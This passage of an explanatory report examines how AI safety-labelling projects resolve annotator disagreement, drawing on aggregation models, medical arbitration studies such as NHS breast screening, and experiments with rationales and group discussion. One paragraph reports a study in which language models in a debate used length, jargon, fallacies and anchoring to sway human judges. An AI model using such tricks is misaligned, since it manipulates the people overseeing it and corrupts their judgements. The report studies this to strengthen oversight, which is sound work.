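2. Use the guesses to estimate how common each label is and how often each annotator gives each label when it is wrong.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter show what step 3 does in an example with two categories, which could be "harmful" and "harmless". Twenty per cent of items are harmful, and three annotators have these habits:

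| Annotator | Calls harmful items "harmful" | Calls harmless items "harmful" | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

For each possible true label, the model multiplies how common it is by the probability that the annotators would then respond as they did:

- harmful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

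The probability that the item is harmful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, so the model labels it not harmful, against the two-to-one majority. The probability is low partly because harmful items are rare, but even if half of all items were harmful, it would be only 34%.

A project can also use the model to find labels that are uncertain even though the annotators agree. If only A and B had labelled the item, the probability that it was harmful would be about 50%. A two-stage pipeline would accept their shared label without review, as it does whenever annotators agree, but a project using the model could send the item to an arbitrator.

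Weighting helps most when annotators differ in reliability or in the kind of mistake they make. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a pool of five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's model recovered 88.7%. In a separate simulation where mistakes depended on the true category, the model's advantage over majority voting grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points. *STABLEVAL* (2026) also found majority voting less stable than the model when strict and lenient annotators were mixed. The model needs enough labels from each annotator to estimate their habits. With one pair of annotators and no other information, it cannot determine which is more reliable.

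### Contested items

Now suppose that 30% of potential annotators would judge an item harmful, and that nobody has misread anything. The table gives the probability that the final label is "harmful". The arbitrator hasn't seen the annotators' reasons.

| Procedure | Probability of "harmful" |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, both must flag it | 0.09 |
| Majority of five | 0.163 |
| Majority of three | 0.216 |
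| Two annotators and an arbitrator from the same pool | 0.216 |
| One annotator | 0.30 |
| Two annotators, either can flag it | 0.51 |

If the project recruits only from a group in which 60% judge the item harmful, a majority of three will label it harmful with probability 0.648. Mixed panels fall in between. With annotators from the general pool and an arbitrator from the group, the probability is 0.342. With annotators from the group and an arbitrator from the general pool, it is 0.504. In this example the choice of annotators matters more than the choice of arbitrator, because the arbitrator decides only when the annotators disagree.

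In Condorcet's theorem, a larger panel is more likely to find the correct answer, but here it is only more likely to return the majority's view. If 30% of annotators would label an item "harmful", the probability of that label falls from 0.30 with one annotator to 0.163 with a majority vote of five, and approaches zero as the panel grows. Repeated panels would therefore give more consistent labels as their size increased, which could look like greater reliability. Munir and colleagues similarly complain that researchers mistake manufactured consensus for good data. Choosing a single annotator at random preserves the 30% on average across many such items, but the label on any one item then depends on who was chosen.

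The theorem's first condition is the one that fails. It requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have such answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a standard that people constructed together could be enough if it existed before the vote. A clear enough written rule from a developer might therefore supply a correct answer to "does this break the rule?" without supplying one to "is this harmful?".

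Dawid and Skene's model has a related problem because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that, in practice, this requires errors to come from slips or inattention rather than systematic biases related to the content. Annotators who share a stricter standard violate this assumption whenever they object to the same things.

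Suppose two annotators each flag 90% of the items that everyone considers harmful. One shares the majority's standard and flags 5% of the rest. The other also objects to a kind of item the majority accepts, and flags 30% of the rest. If the aggregation model treats the majority's standard as the truth, a "harmful" label from the first annotator multiplies the odds of harm by 18 (0.90 / 0.05), and one from the second by only 3 (0.90 / 0.30). The stricter annotator therefore loses influence over every item, including those where the two standards agree. Ivey and colleagues designed NUTMEG to avoid this problem.

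The arbitration formula also fails, because *p* and *q* are probabilities of being right. On a contested item, an arbitrator from the same pool who hasn't read the reasons just adds a third vote. An arbitrator from another group shifts the result towards that group's standard.

For this one item, the procedures above give probabilities from 0.09 to 0.648 without anyone making a mistake. Choosing the pool and the decision rule is therefore partly a choice of values, which calculation can at least make explicit. Releasing the answer goes against the judgement of 30% of people, and blocking it goes against the judgement of 70%. If a developer counts everyone's judgement equally, blocking is better only if wrongly exposing someone to harm is more than 70 / 30, or about 2.3, times as bad as wrongly withholding an answer. The developer has to decide how the two errors compare, and needs far more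 than two or three labels to estimate the 30%.

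## What happens to accuracy when arbitration is tested against a reference answer?

Measuring how arbitration affects accuracy requires knowing the right answers, which are often available in medicine. If two doctors disagree about a scan, researchers can check whether the patient develops the disease within a few years, or have a panel of specialists study the scan more closely than a busy clinic would. They can then count the mistakes that arbitration removes and the ones it adds, numbers that have to be assumed when using the formulas for arbitration. Researchers have no similar way to settle a disagreement about whether a joke is offensive.

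Medical studies of arbitration mostly use two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. In safety labelling, these would be the share of harmful answers that annotators flag and the share of harmless answers that they pass.

### Eye specialists and their own consensus

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The specialists graded 1,813 usable images alone, on a five-step scale. They then discussed every image on which they had differed until they agreed, and the agreed grades became the reference answer. Three ophthalmologists, who took no part in the discussion, graded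 the same images. The table shows how well each grader detected moderate or worse disease:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 images, raising 97 and lowering 16. It moved the 25 images that the majority vote had missed up into the "moderate or worse" range and moved 10 others out of it.

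This comparison partly favours adjudication, because the consensus is right by definition. If one specialist had talked the other two out of a correct grade, their original grade would count as the mistake. The specialists' scores are also too high because their grades helped form the reference answer. The same thing happens when a project grades annotators against arbitrated labels. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this incorporation bias.

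The ophthalmologists' results avoid some of this circularity, and their majority vote was at least seven points more sensitive than any of them alone. That supports voting over a single grader. The evidence that discussion improves on voting is less direct. When Krause and colleagues gave their computer model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus grades, but by only about 1% against the majority grades. Sharper images should help a model detect tiny lesions, so the consensus grades probably reflected real lesions that the vote had missed. However, the researchers had also tuned the model on consensus grades from other images, which may have taught it to grade as the consensus did.

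The discussion also showed why the specialists had disagreed. Dust on a lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. A microaneurysm can look like a small haemorrhage, and the choice between them can decide whether the disease counts as mild or moderate. The specialists also found that the standard definitions left some boundaries between grades unclear. Many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

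One disagreement arose because the specialists were using different rules. When judging a related condition, diabetic macular oedema, some counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina, but the protocol set the limit at one. A vote would have decided each image by whichever rule most of the panel used. The discussion revealed the mismatch, and the specialists reviewed the affected images again.

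Krause and colleagues also describe arbitration by a senior grader, but they tested only voting and discussion. The best evidence on arbitration itself comes from breast screening.

### The NHS breast-screening study

In the NHS programme, two people read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) analysed past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. In the human arm, the first two opinions came from the original readers. In the AI arm, a Google system replaced the second reader.

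Twenty-two experienced readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases across the two arms. Each pair looked at the woman's current mammogram and any earlier ones, then saw the first opinions, including any areas the AI had marked, and made a joint decision.

Because the mammograms were old, Warren and colleagues could check what had happened to each woman over the next 39 months. In all, 723 had developed cancer. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers, and 136 were interval cancers, which surfaced between screenings. The next routine screening, about three years later, found the other 235. In this table, "before" means that a recall by either reader counts as a recall:

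| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the AI arm, arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall. It also cancelled the recall of 117 women who had cancer or later developed it, about a quarter of all such women the first readers had flagged.

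Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged more than twice as many of the interval and next-screening cancers as the human arm, so the AI seemed likely to find cancers earlier. Arbitration removed most of that advantage. The two arms' final results were similar, and Warren and colleagues concluded that the AI arm was no worse than the human arm, using a margin of five percentage points.

### Comparing with the right baseline

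Part of the fall in sensitivity follows from the baseline, which used the most cautious rule available and recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. Arbitrators saw only women from this group, so they could cancel recalls but not add any. Sensitivity therefore could not rise, and specificity could not fall.

Arbitration looks better when compared with a single reader. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, studied five NHS services, including the same two centres. The first human reader alone had a sensitivity of 43.7% and a specificity of 95.2%. Both are lower than the human arm's results after arbitration, although the two studies cover different sets of women.

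*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports similar results from a much larger dataset, covering 805,206 women in England. The first reader recalled 4.76% of the women. The two readers together recalled 6.19%, and arbitration reduced this to 4.08%. Screening detected 7,055 cancers, including 627 that only the second reader had spotted. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than one reader while recalling fewer women. These figures can't show how many cancers the arbitrators dismissed.

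None of the breast studies compares arbitration with a third reader who votes without seeing the first two opinions. They show that arbitration can improve on a single reader, but not that it improves on a majority vote.

### The correct warnings that arbitrators overruled

From the percentages and group sizes that Warren and colleagues report, it is possible to work out what share of the first readers' recalls arbitration removed:

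| Women recalled by either reader | Removed, human arm | Removed, AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 7% (26 of 352) | 7% (24 of 349) |
| Interval cancer | 62% (13 of 21) | 73% (32 of 44) |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 57% (17 of 30) | 76% (61 of 80) |
| No cancer | about 60% | about 73% |

The arbitrators kept most of the recalls for cancers that the original screening found. They rejected correct warnings of cancers that appeared later about as often as they rejected false alarms, which suggests they could hardly tell the two apart. The pattern is the same in both arms, so distrust of the AI can't be the whole explanation, though the human arm's numbers are small.

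Many of these cancers may have been impossible to see at the time. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram to reviewers who knew that cancer had followed.

In 93 cases, arbitrators overruled the AI when it had recalled a woman who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen were cancers from that screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 came to light at the next screening. Calling all 93 recalls correct is generous to the AI. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of these women, and the AI's marks were as follows:

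| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| Only the cancer | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| The wrong place | 36 |

In those 36 cases, an arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area may have judged it correctly. Recalling the woman might still have led doctors to the cancer, but there is no way to know. For the other 48 women, the AI had found at least one cancer and the arbitrators decided against recall.

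Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no explanation or confidence score. It also didn't use earlier mammograms, whereas arbitrators could see that a suspicious area had looked the same three years before. When arbitrators dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged, the AI had also misplaced an average of 1.27 boxes per woman, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Arbitrators knew which opinion came from the AI, which may also have affected their decisions.

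The study's arbitrators sometimes reached different decisions from the original arbitrators about the same women. The original screening had recalled all 352 women whose cancers it found, but in the human arm, where the first opinions were the original ones, the study's arbitrators wrongly dismissed 26 of them. This is a partial measure of consistency, because it counts only cases that the original process got right. The study's arbitrators also worked outside normal hours, had no patient depending on their decision and sometimes lacked a record of where the first readers had seen a problem.

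### Arbitration in live screening

Radiologists also dismiss some correct warnings in routine practice. Martiniussen and colleagues followed 487,118 women in Norway's screening programme, where two radiologists discuss any mammogram that either finds suspicious and consult a third if they can't agree. Of the 911 interval cancers that appeared within two years, 117 were in women who had been flagged by at least one radiologist but dismissed after discussion. After adjusting for age and whether it was a first screening, the odds of interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for dismissed women as for women neither radiologist had flagged.

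The overruled opinion was therefore still informative. But the programme dismissed 30,242 women, so recalling them all would have meant testing roughly 260 women for each interval cancer. Arbitration could not have helped 735 of the 911 women with interval cancer, because neither radiologist had flagged them.

Arbitrators do sometimes accept a lone warning that turns out to be right. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used an AI as an extra reader in a Scottish screening service. Human arbitrators reviewed 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged after the normal process had ended without a recall. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of those 11 had already been through arbitration once without being recalled.

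Those 11 cancers are a gain on the 106 that routine screening found. The three-year follow-up is not yet available, so the number of cancers the arbitrators missed among the other 1,290 women is unknown. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November on an English trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, which should provide more evidence on AI in screening.

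### Two trigger rules and their workloads

The two London centres had different rules for when to arbitrate. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers wanted to recall went straight for tests. Centre 2 arbitrated every recall, even when both readers agreed.

| | Centre 1: disagreements only | Centre 2: all recalls |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 (3.9% of women) | 2,558 (11.3%) |
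| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 (9.4%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |
| Increase with AI | 142% | 22% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration, AI arm | 50.1% | 48.4% |
| Specificity after arbitration, AI arm | 97.0% | 96.6% |

The AI added far more work at centre 1 than at centre 2, because at centre 1 it disagreed with the first reader much more often than the second human reader had. At centre 2, many of the women it flagged would have gone to arbitration anyway.

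Accuracy after arbitration was similar at the two centres, although specificity in the human arm before arbitration was 93.6% at centre 1 and 88.8% at centre 2. Warren and colleagues attribute this difference to the centres' arbitration practices. Readers may recall women more freely when they know that someone will check every recall, and annotators might flag answers more freely for the same reason.

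When only disagreements go to arbitration, arbitrators cannot overturn a correct warning that both readers gave. In the human arm, arbitration dismissed 8 of the 169 cancers that screening had originally found at centre 1, and 18 of 183 at centre 2. The difference could be due to chance or to the centres' different readers and patients. Neither rule sends a case to arbitration when both readers see nothing wrong. In the AI arm, 250 of the 723 women with cancer missed arbitration for this reason, more than twice as many as the arbitrators wrongly dismissed.

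Replacing the second reader still saved time overall. Warren and colleagues report that reading time fell by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. But if one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, as they assume, their counts give reductions of only about 33% and 34%. With the same assumption, Kelly and colleagues estimated a 32% saving across five services, with 46% fewer ordinary readings and 60% more arbitrations.

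Kelly and colleagues also estimated that using the AI as second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%, but they counted cancers before arbitration. In the arbitration study, the detection rate was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference of about 3% that could easily be chance. Similarly, a developer who improves the first stage of a labelling pipeline can't assume that the final labels will improve as much.

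### What carries over to labelling model outputs

In labelling too, an arbitrator who reviews flagged answers can remove false alarms but may also overrule the one annotator who noticed a real problem. The risk is probably greatest when the problem is subtle, as it was with interval cancers, the ones that appeared later. An average over all items can hide this difference. In the AI arm, overall sensitivity fell by a quarter, while sensitivity to interval cancers fell by almost three quarters.

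The size of the effect in breast screening probably doesn't carry over to STAR. Breast-screening services use arbitration largely to reduce unnecessary recalls, whereas STAR asked its arbitrators for an honest third opinion. About 93% of the arbitrated screening cases involved no cancer, so arbitrators had good reason to expect a false alarm. STAR's annotators flagged between a third and a half of the dialogues in the published comparisons, so its arbitrators had less reason to assume a flag was wrong. Violations may be much rarer in ordinary chatbot use, where arbitration might look more like breast screening. STAR's arbitrators also read written reasons, while the screening arbitrators had only boxes from the AI.

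The kinds of reference answers used in medicine work for some rules but not others. A pharmacist can check whether a chatbot gave the right maximum dose. An expert panel can also provide a reasonable reference for whether an answer breaks a clearly written rule, because everything the panel needs is in the answer and the rule. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, similarly treats experts' reading of an X-ray as an adequate reference for what the image shows, but not for whether the patient has the disease. A panel likewise can't tell from reading the blood-pressure answer whether patients who followed it would come to harm.

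For hate speech and other contested harms, no later event shows that the overruled annotator was right. User complaints after release provide some follow-up but depend on who sees the output and who chooses to complain. Researchers can still test whether arbitration is repeatable, which the STAR team did not do. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, two panels of three radiologists separately resolved their disagreements, so researchers can compare the panels' final labels.

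For harms with checkable answers, a developer could run a small version of the NHS test. It could plant known errors, some obvious and some subtle, in a set of chatbot answers and mix these answers with correct ones. After two annotators had labelled the set and an arbitrator had ruled, the developer could count how many correct warnings survived when only one annotator had raised them, and how many false alarms the arbitrator removed.

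## Should the arbitrator see the annotators' reasons, or should the annotators talk?

STAR's arbitrators read both annotators' reasons before ruling. A project could instead ask a third person who sees only the item to label it, show each annotator the other's argument, or let the two talk. Reasons can include facts that are missing from the label, but people who have heard them no longer give independent opinions.

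### What each method adds and what it gives up

Suppose the first annotator called the blood-pressure answer harmful because some of these drugs are dangerous to cut back without supervision, and the second annotator didn't know that.

| Second stage | New information | Independence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind third label | Another person's judgement, without reasons | None |
| Arbitrator reads rationales | Both annotators' reasons | The ruling depends on what the annotators wrote |
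| Annotators reconsider | One argument against each annotator's answer | The revised labels depend on each other, but the first labels don't |
| Live discussion | Questions, replies and corrections | The final labels depend on each other, and first labels on later items may too |

A blind third annotator may not know about the drugs either, and would then help outvote the one person who does. The other three methods let annotators pass the fact on, but annotators can pass on a confidently stated falsehood just as easily.

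Agreement is also weaker evidence when one person has seen the other's reasons. If an arbitrator reads the warning about the drugs and accepts it, only one person has noticed the danger independently. For the same reason, a project should calculate kappa from the labels its annotators gave before any exchange.

### Reading one counterargument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked online workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Some rules in the official guidelines are surprising. For example, a national politician counts as having lived in the country, but working in a city doesn't count as living there. The researchers picked 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard.

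Accuracy from blind labels levelled off after three or four workers and never passed 65%, even with a weighting method like Dawid and Skene's, because most workers made the same mistakes.

In the alternative, workers answered, wrote a justification, then read an argument for the opposite answer and could change their mind. In a test on 10 of the sentences, 51 workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, while 116 who went through all three steps were right 71% of the time. The second group's first answers were already 66% right, so more than half of the gain came before they changed anything. Having to justify answers may make people more careful, which would be a reason to collect rationales regardless of who reads them. But the researchers couldn't rule out that less careful workers had dropped out of the longer task.

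The full system collected arguments as it ran and kept only workers who had written relatively complex justifications during training. At the same cost, it reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for the weighting method.

The correct answer to all 20 questions was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would have counted as an improvement. The experiments therefore can't show how often the same method would persuade people to accept a false claim.

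Drapeau and colleagues also ran an early trial closer to STAR's arbitration, in which workers saw arguments for both sides before answering. These workers were no more likely to choose the correct answer, and the researchers dropped the idea. They give no figures, and trained arbitrators might do better than online workers, but the result is a reason to doubt that reading both sides improves a ruling by itself.

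### Live discussion

Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018), in *Cicero*, had pairs of workers who had given different answers discuss them by text chat, using the same 20 sentences and three more. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in a group that read a single stored counterargument.

The groups were small, with 38 workers in discussions and 12 in the comparison group. A chat took 225 seconds of worker time on average, partly because people had to wait for replies, while reading a counterargument and reconsidering took 14 seconds. Discussion therefore took about 16 times as long and produced roughly two and a half times the gain.

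Discussion is most useful when there are many possible answers, because nobody can write an argument in advance against all of them. In a second experiment, 12 workers had to choose the one word from a list of seven to ten that fitted some clues and avoided others. Their accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% after discussion. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the questions. The researchers had also checked that each question had a single best answer, which people could probably recognise once somebody pointed it out, whereas many safety judgements have no such answer.

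Chen and colleagues read the transcripts to see why workers changed their answers. In the sentence task, 79% of changes came from being convinced by an argument and 18% from learning what the rules meant. The researchers had split the guidelines into five short, named rules because arguments that referred to the guidelines had been more persuasive in early trials. Workers used the names in 70% of discussions, although this didn't make them more likely to agree. Naming the clauses of a safety policy could also let the developer count how often people argue about each one.

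Workers also carried arguments from one chat to the next. In 16% of the sentence discussions that reached the right answer, someone explicitly drew on an earlier discussion. Workers may learn from this, but it can also spread one person's misreading through a team.

### Which disagreements can people resolve?

Both of those studies used questions with correct answers. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared a similar sentence task with a more subjective one, deciding whether a product review was sarcastic. It used reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two.

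In the main condition, 316 workers first labelled items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. After two rounds of chat, each member privately chose one of the original labels or a third option, "irresolvable".

Discussion made workers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Two smaller groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one after seeing how others had answered and the other with no new information, and neither improved detectably. This suggests that the reasons helped, not just knowing that somebody disagreed. However, the comparison leaves out answers that workers changed to "irresolvable", so it would overstate the benefit of discussion if workers used that option for the hardest sentences.

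Groups didn't find sarcasm significantly harder to resolve than the sentence task. What mattered more was why members thought they had disagreed. The researchers' regression gives the following odds of reaching agreement when every member named a cause, relative to when nobody did:

| Cause of disagreement | Relative odds of agreement |
|---|---|
| The case is subjective | 0.12 |
| The evidence is contradictory | 0.23 |
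| The definition is fuzzy | 0.23 |

Members named these causes after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it. The researchers also offered a bonus if everyone in a group chose the expert answer, which gave members a reason to agree even on sarcasm.

Groups that reached agreement weren't always correct. Among the resolved cases with known answers, groups were more likely to be right when they blamed missing context and less likely when they said the case needed expertise. Groups were also less likely to agree, or to agree correctly, when members contributed equally, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps in the more successful groups, the person who understood the rule did most of the talking.

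Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that their method discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. In 136 groups that started two against one, they found no significant difference between how often the original majority won and how often it didn't. The cases it didn't win include those that stayed unresolved as well as wins for the minority, so the result shows that majorities often failed to persuade the third person, but not that minorities won equally often.

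Organising the discussions was difficult. About 22% of workers left before the end, and the researchers had to exclude 110 of the 418 groups.

### Choosing a remedy for each item

If talking can't fix missing context, a project could try to identify the problem before choosing a remedy. Chen and Zhang (2023) did this in *Judgment Sieve* by asking annotators for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. A wide range means the annotator is unsure, while ranges in different places mean the annotators disagree.

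The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. For two annotators with ranges of equal width on a scale from 0 to 1, the disagreement score is:

disagreement = width of a range − share of the range that overlaps with the other

The width is roughly the overlap to expect if the ranges fell at random, so a positive score means that annotators overlap less than chance would predict. Three invented cases show how the scores behave:

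| First range | Second range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.23 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first pair is unsure but compatible, and the second disagrees. The annotators in the third pair are certain of opposite answers, yet their disagreement score is close to zero because their ranges are so narrow. This is a flaw in the formula, and a project using the score could miss the firmest conflicts over values.

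Items above a threshold for ambiguity get more context. Items above a threshold for disagreement go to deliberation, in which a small group discusses the item and writes a new guideline for everyone. New annotators then label the item using that guideline.

Chen and Zhang tested both remedies on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which workers rated for toxicity. To provide context, they showed workers the comment that each one replied to. Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth.

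Each set had only five comments, a tenth of the 50, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme when new people rate the same items. Some of the improvement might therefore have happened without any remedy. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because on each set only the matching remedy produced a significant reduction.

Applying either change to every comment was less successful. Adding context to all of them raised disagreement by 3.5%, below the researchers' threshold for significance. Perhaps people who understood the situation better found new things to disagree about. Giving everyone the new guidelines had no significant effect on either score. The guideline "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" is clear but covers few comments. Under another, condescending statements were likely to be toxic, but annotators had to decide what was condescending.

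The researchers then simulated the full method, applying context or guidelines only to comments in the top tenth for ambiguity or disagreement. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell slightly, but the change wasn't significant once they included the comments that received no remedy. Matching the remedy to the problem is sensible, but this is weak evidence for it.

### What can sway an arbitrator?

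A well-written argument can persuade annotators to choose a wrong answer. In an early version of their system, Drapeau and colleagues found that almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer after reading a bad argument as adopted one after reading a sound argument. They later compared workers' arguments with expert arguments they had written themselves. Workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading an expert's, but the share of changes that led to the correct answer was about the same.

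Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested specific rhetorical tricks in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Two language models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, one side used extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (fixing the judge's attention on an early piece of information). The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a significant effect.

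This may overstate the danger for arbitration. The judges hadn't read the original story, whereas an arbitrator can check a rationale against the chatbot's answer. The researchers also kept only debates in which the trick had shifted the verdict of at least one language model. Even so, annotators who write fluently could win more disputes, and people working in a second language might be at a disadvantage.

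Seniority could have a similar effect, although these experiments don't measure it. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist decided disputed cases with both annotators' answers, evidence and comments side by side. Expertise is a good reason to give someone that role, but seniority is a greater risk in a discussion, where a junior annotator may give way to a senior one. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), the two people who discussed their scores were the study's own authors. They discussed ratings of a model's advice that were at least two points apart and jointly chose the final score. The written explanation of a joint score may not show whether one person was persuaded or just gave in.

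The case for hiding an opinion's source from arbitrators is less clear. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists each review mammograms from 220 women after seeing a first reader's marks. Whether the marks came from an AI or another radiologist was randomized, as was whether the second reader knew which. Second readers corrected a mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't (p = 0.029). The abstract attributes this difference to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the figures also include human first readers.

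The second readers had received information about the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so they knew what to look for. Someone who knows only that "an AI said this" might react differently. Arbitrators in the NHS arbitration study also knew the source, and they dismissed many cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

Sossavi and colleagues also counted 13 readings in which a second reader dismissed a cancer that the first reader had found. The first reader was the AI in all 13, including six in which the second reader wasn't supposed to know this. Radiologists may have recognised the AI's style of marking even when its identity was hidden, or its correct marks may have been less convincing.

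First opinions may also have anchored the second readers. In 32 of the 52 readings where the first reader missed a cancer, the second reader missed it too. These cancers may have been hard to see. The study can't separate the two explanations because second readers always saw the first reader's marks.

### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is probably to record the arbitrator's opinion before showing any reasons:

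1. The arbitrator reads the item and the rule, then records a rating.
2. The form shows both rationales in random order, without names or job titles.
3. The arbitrator records a final rating and explains any change.
4. The project keeps both ratings alongside the original labels.

The first rating is a blind third label, so the project gets the comparison with a majority vote that STAR lacks. If some items have known answers, the project can also count how often seeing the reasons improved a rating. But an arbitrator who has already committed to a rating may be reluctant to change it.

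Random order matters because the argument shown first may affect how the arbitrator reads the second. Removing names and job titles protects against deference. After the first rating, the project team could reveal whether an opinion came from a person or a model, along with that source's known typical mistakes.

*Guarding with Judgment*, the November 2026 project on multimodal safety (requests that can include images), separates proposing a ruling from choosing one. Two of five annotators label each case without seeing each other's labels or any model's opinion. For a disputed case, a sixth person and a language model each propose a ruling. The three annotators who haven't labelled the case then vote on the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

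This prevents the lead adjudicator's rank from deciding the outcome, and the original annotators don't vote on their own dispute. But each disputed case needs one more person to write a proposal and three to vote. For 4,964 cases, that adds nearly 20,000 human judgements to about 55,600 initial labels. The voters might also recognise the language model's writing.

Smaller projects can protect the first labels with less effort. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), one annotator was also an author, so the team fixed its criteria for settling disputes before annotation began. It hid automated judgements from the annotators and recorded rulings next to the unchanged labels. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators agreed on only 65% of 120 cases for one question. They relabelled all the cases for that question, still working alone, and agreement rose to 74%. They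 then met to settle the 80 decisions still in dispute across all three questions.

### Matching the method to the disagreement

When a rule is unclear, annotators should discuss it, because they may find that they are reading it differently, as the retina specialists did in the study by Krause and colleagues. The developer can have annotators discuss a sample of the disputed items rather than all of them, then rewrite the rule and test the new wording on people who weren't in the discussion. If the rewrite involves choosing between values, the developer should make that choice rather than leave it to the annotators who happened to take part.

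When a disagreement comes from a missing fact, the best method depends on who has that fact. If the item lacks context, the project should supply it before asking anyone to reconsider. If one annotator knows something the other doesn't, as with the blood-pressure drugs, showing the second annotator the reason may be enough and takes little time. An arbitrator who reads the rationales can also resolve the disagreement if they can check the claim. If neither annotator knows, the item needs an expert, because a discussion between laypeople may only make them confident in a wrong answer.

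Annotators may still disagree about values after they all have the facts. The second annotator might accept that the drugs can be dangerous to reduce and still think that an adult may take that risk. One exchange of reasons helps confirm that this is the real disagreement, but pressing for consensus after that mostly shows who gives way first. Blind labels from a larger, deliberately chosen group show how people divide, and a "can't be resolved" option lets annotators report that the conflict remains. If the developer still needs one label, an arbitrator can supply it by applying the developer's chosen values.

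## How can the disagreement be kept after a decision has been made?

An arbitrator's ruling gives the developer a label to act on, but the developer can also keep the labels it replaces. STAR, for example, keeps all three ratings. Storing existing labels costs very little, though collecting enough of them to show how opinion divides is much more expensive.

### What a full record holds

For the blood-pressure answer, a full record might look like this:

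| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Medical advice, version 3 |
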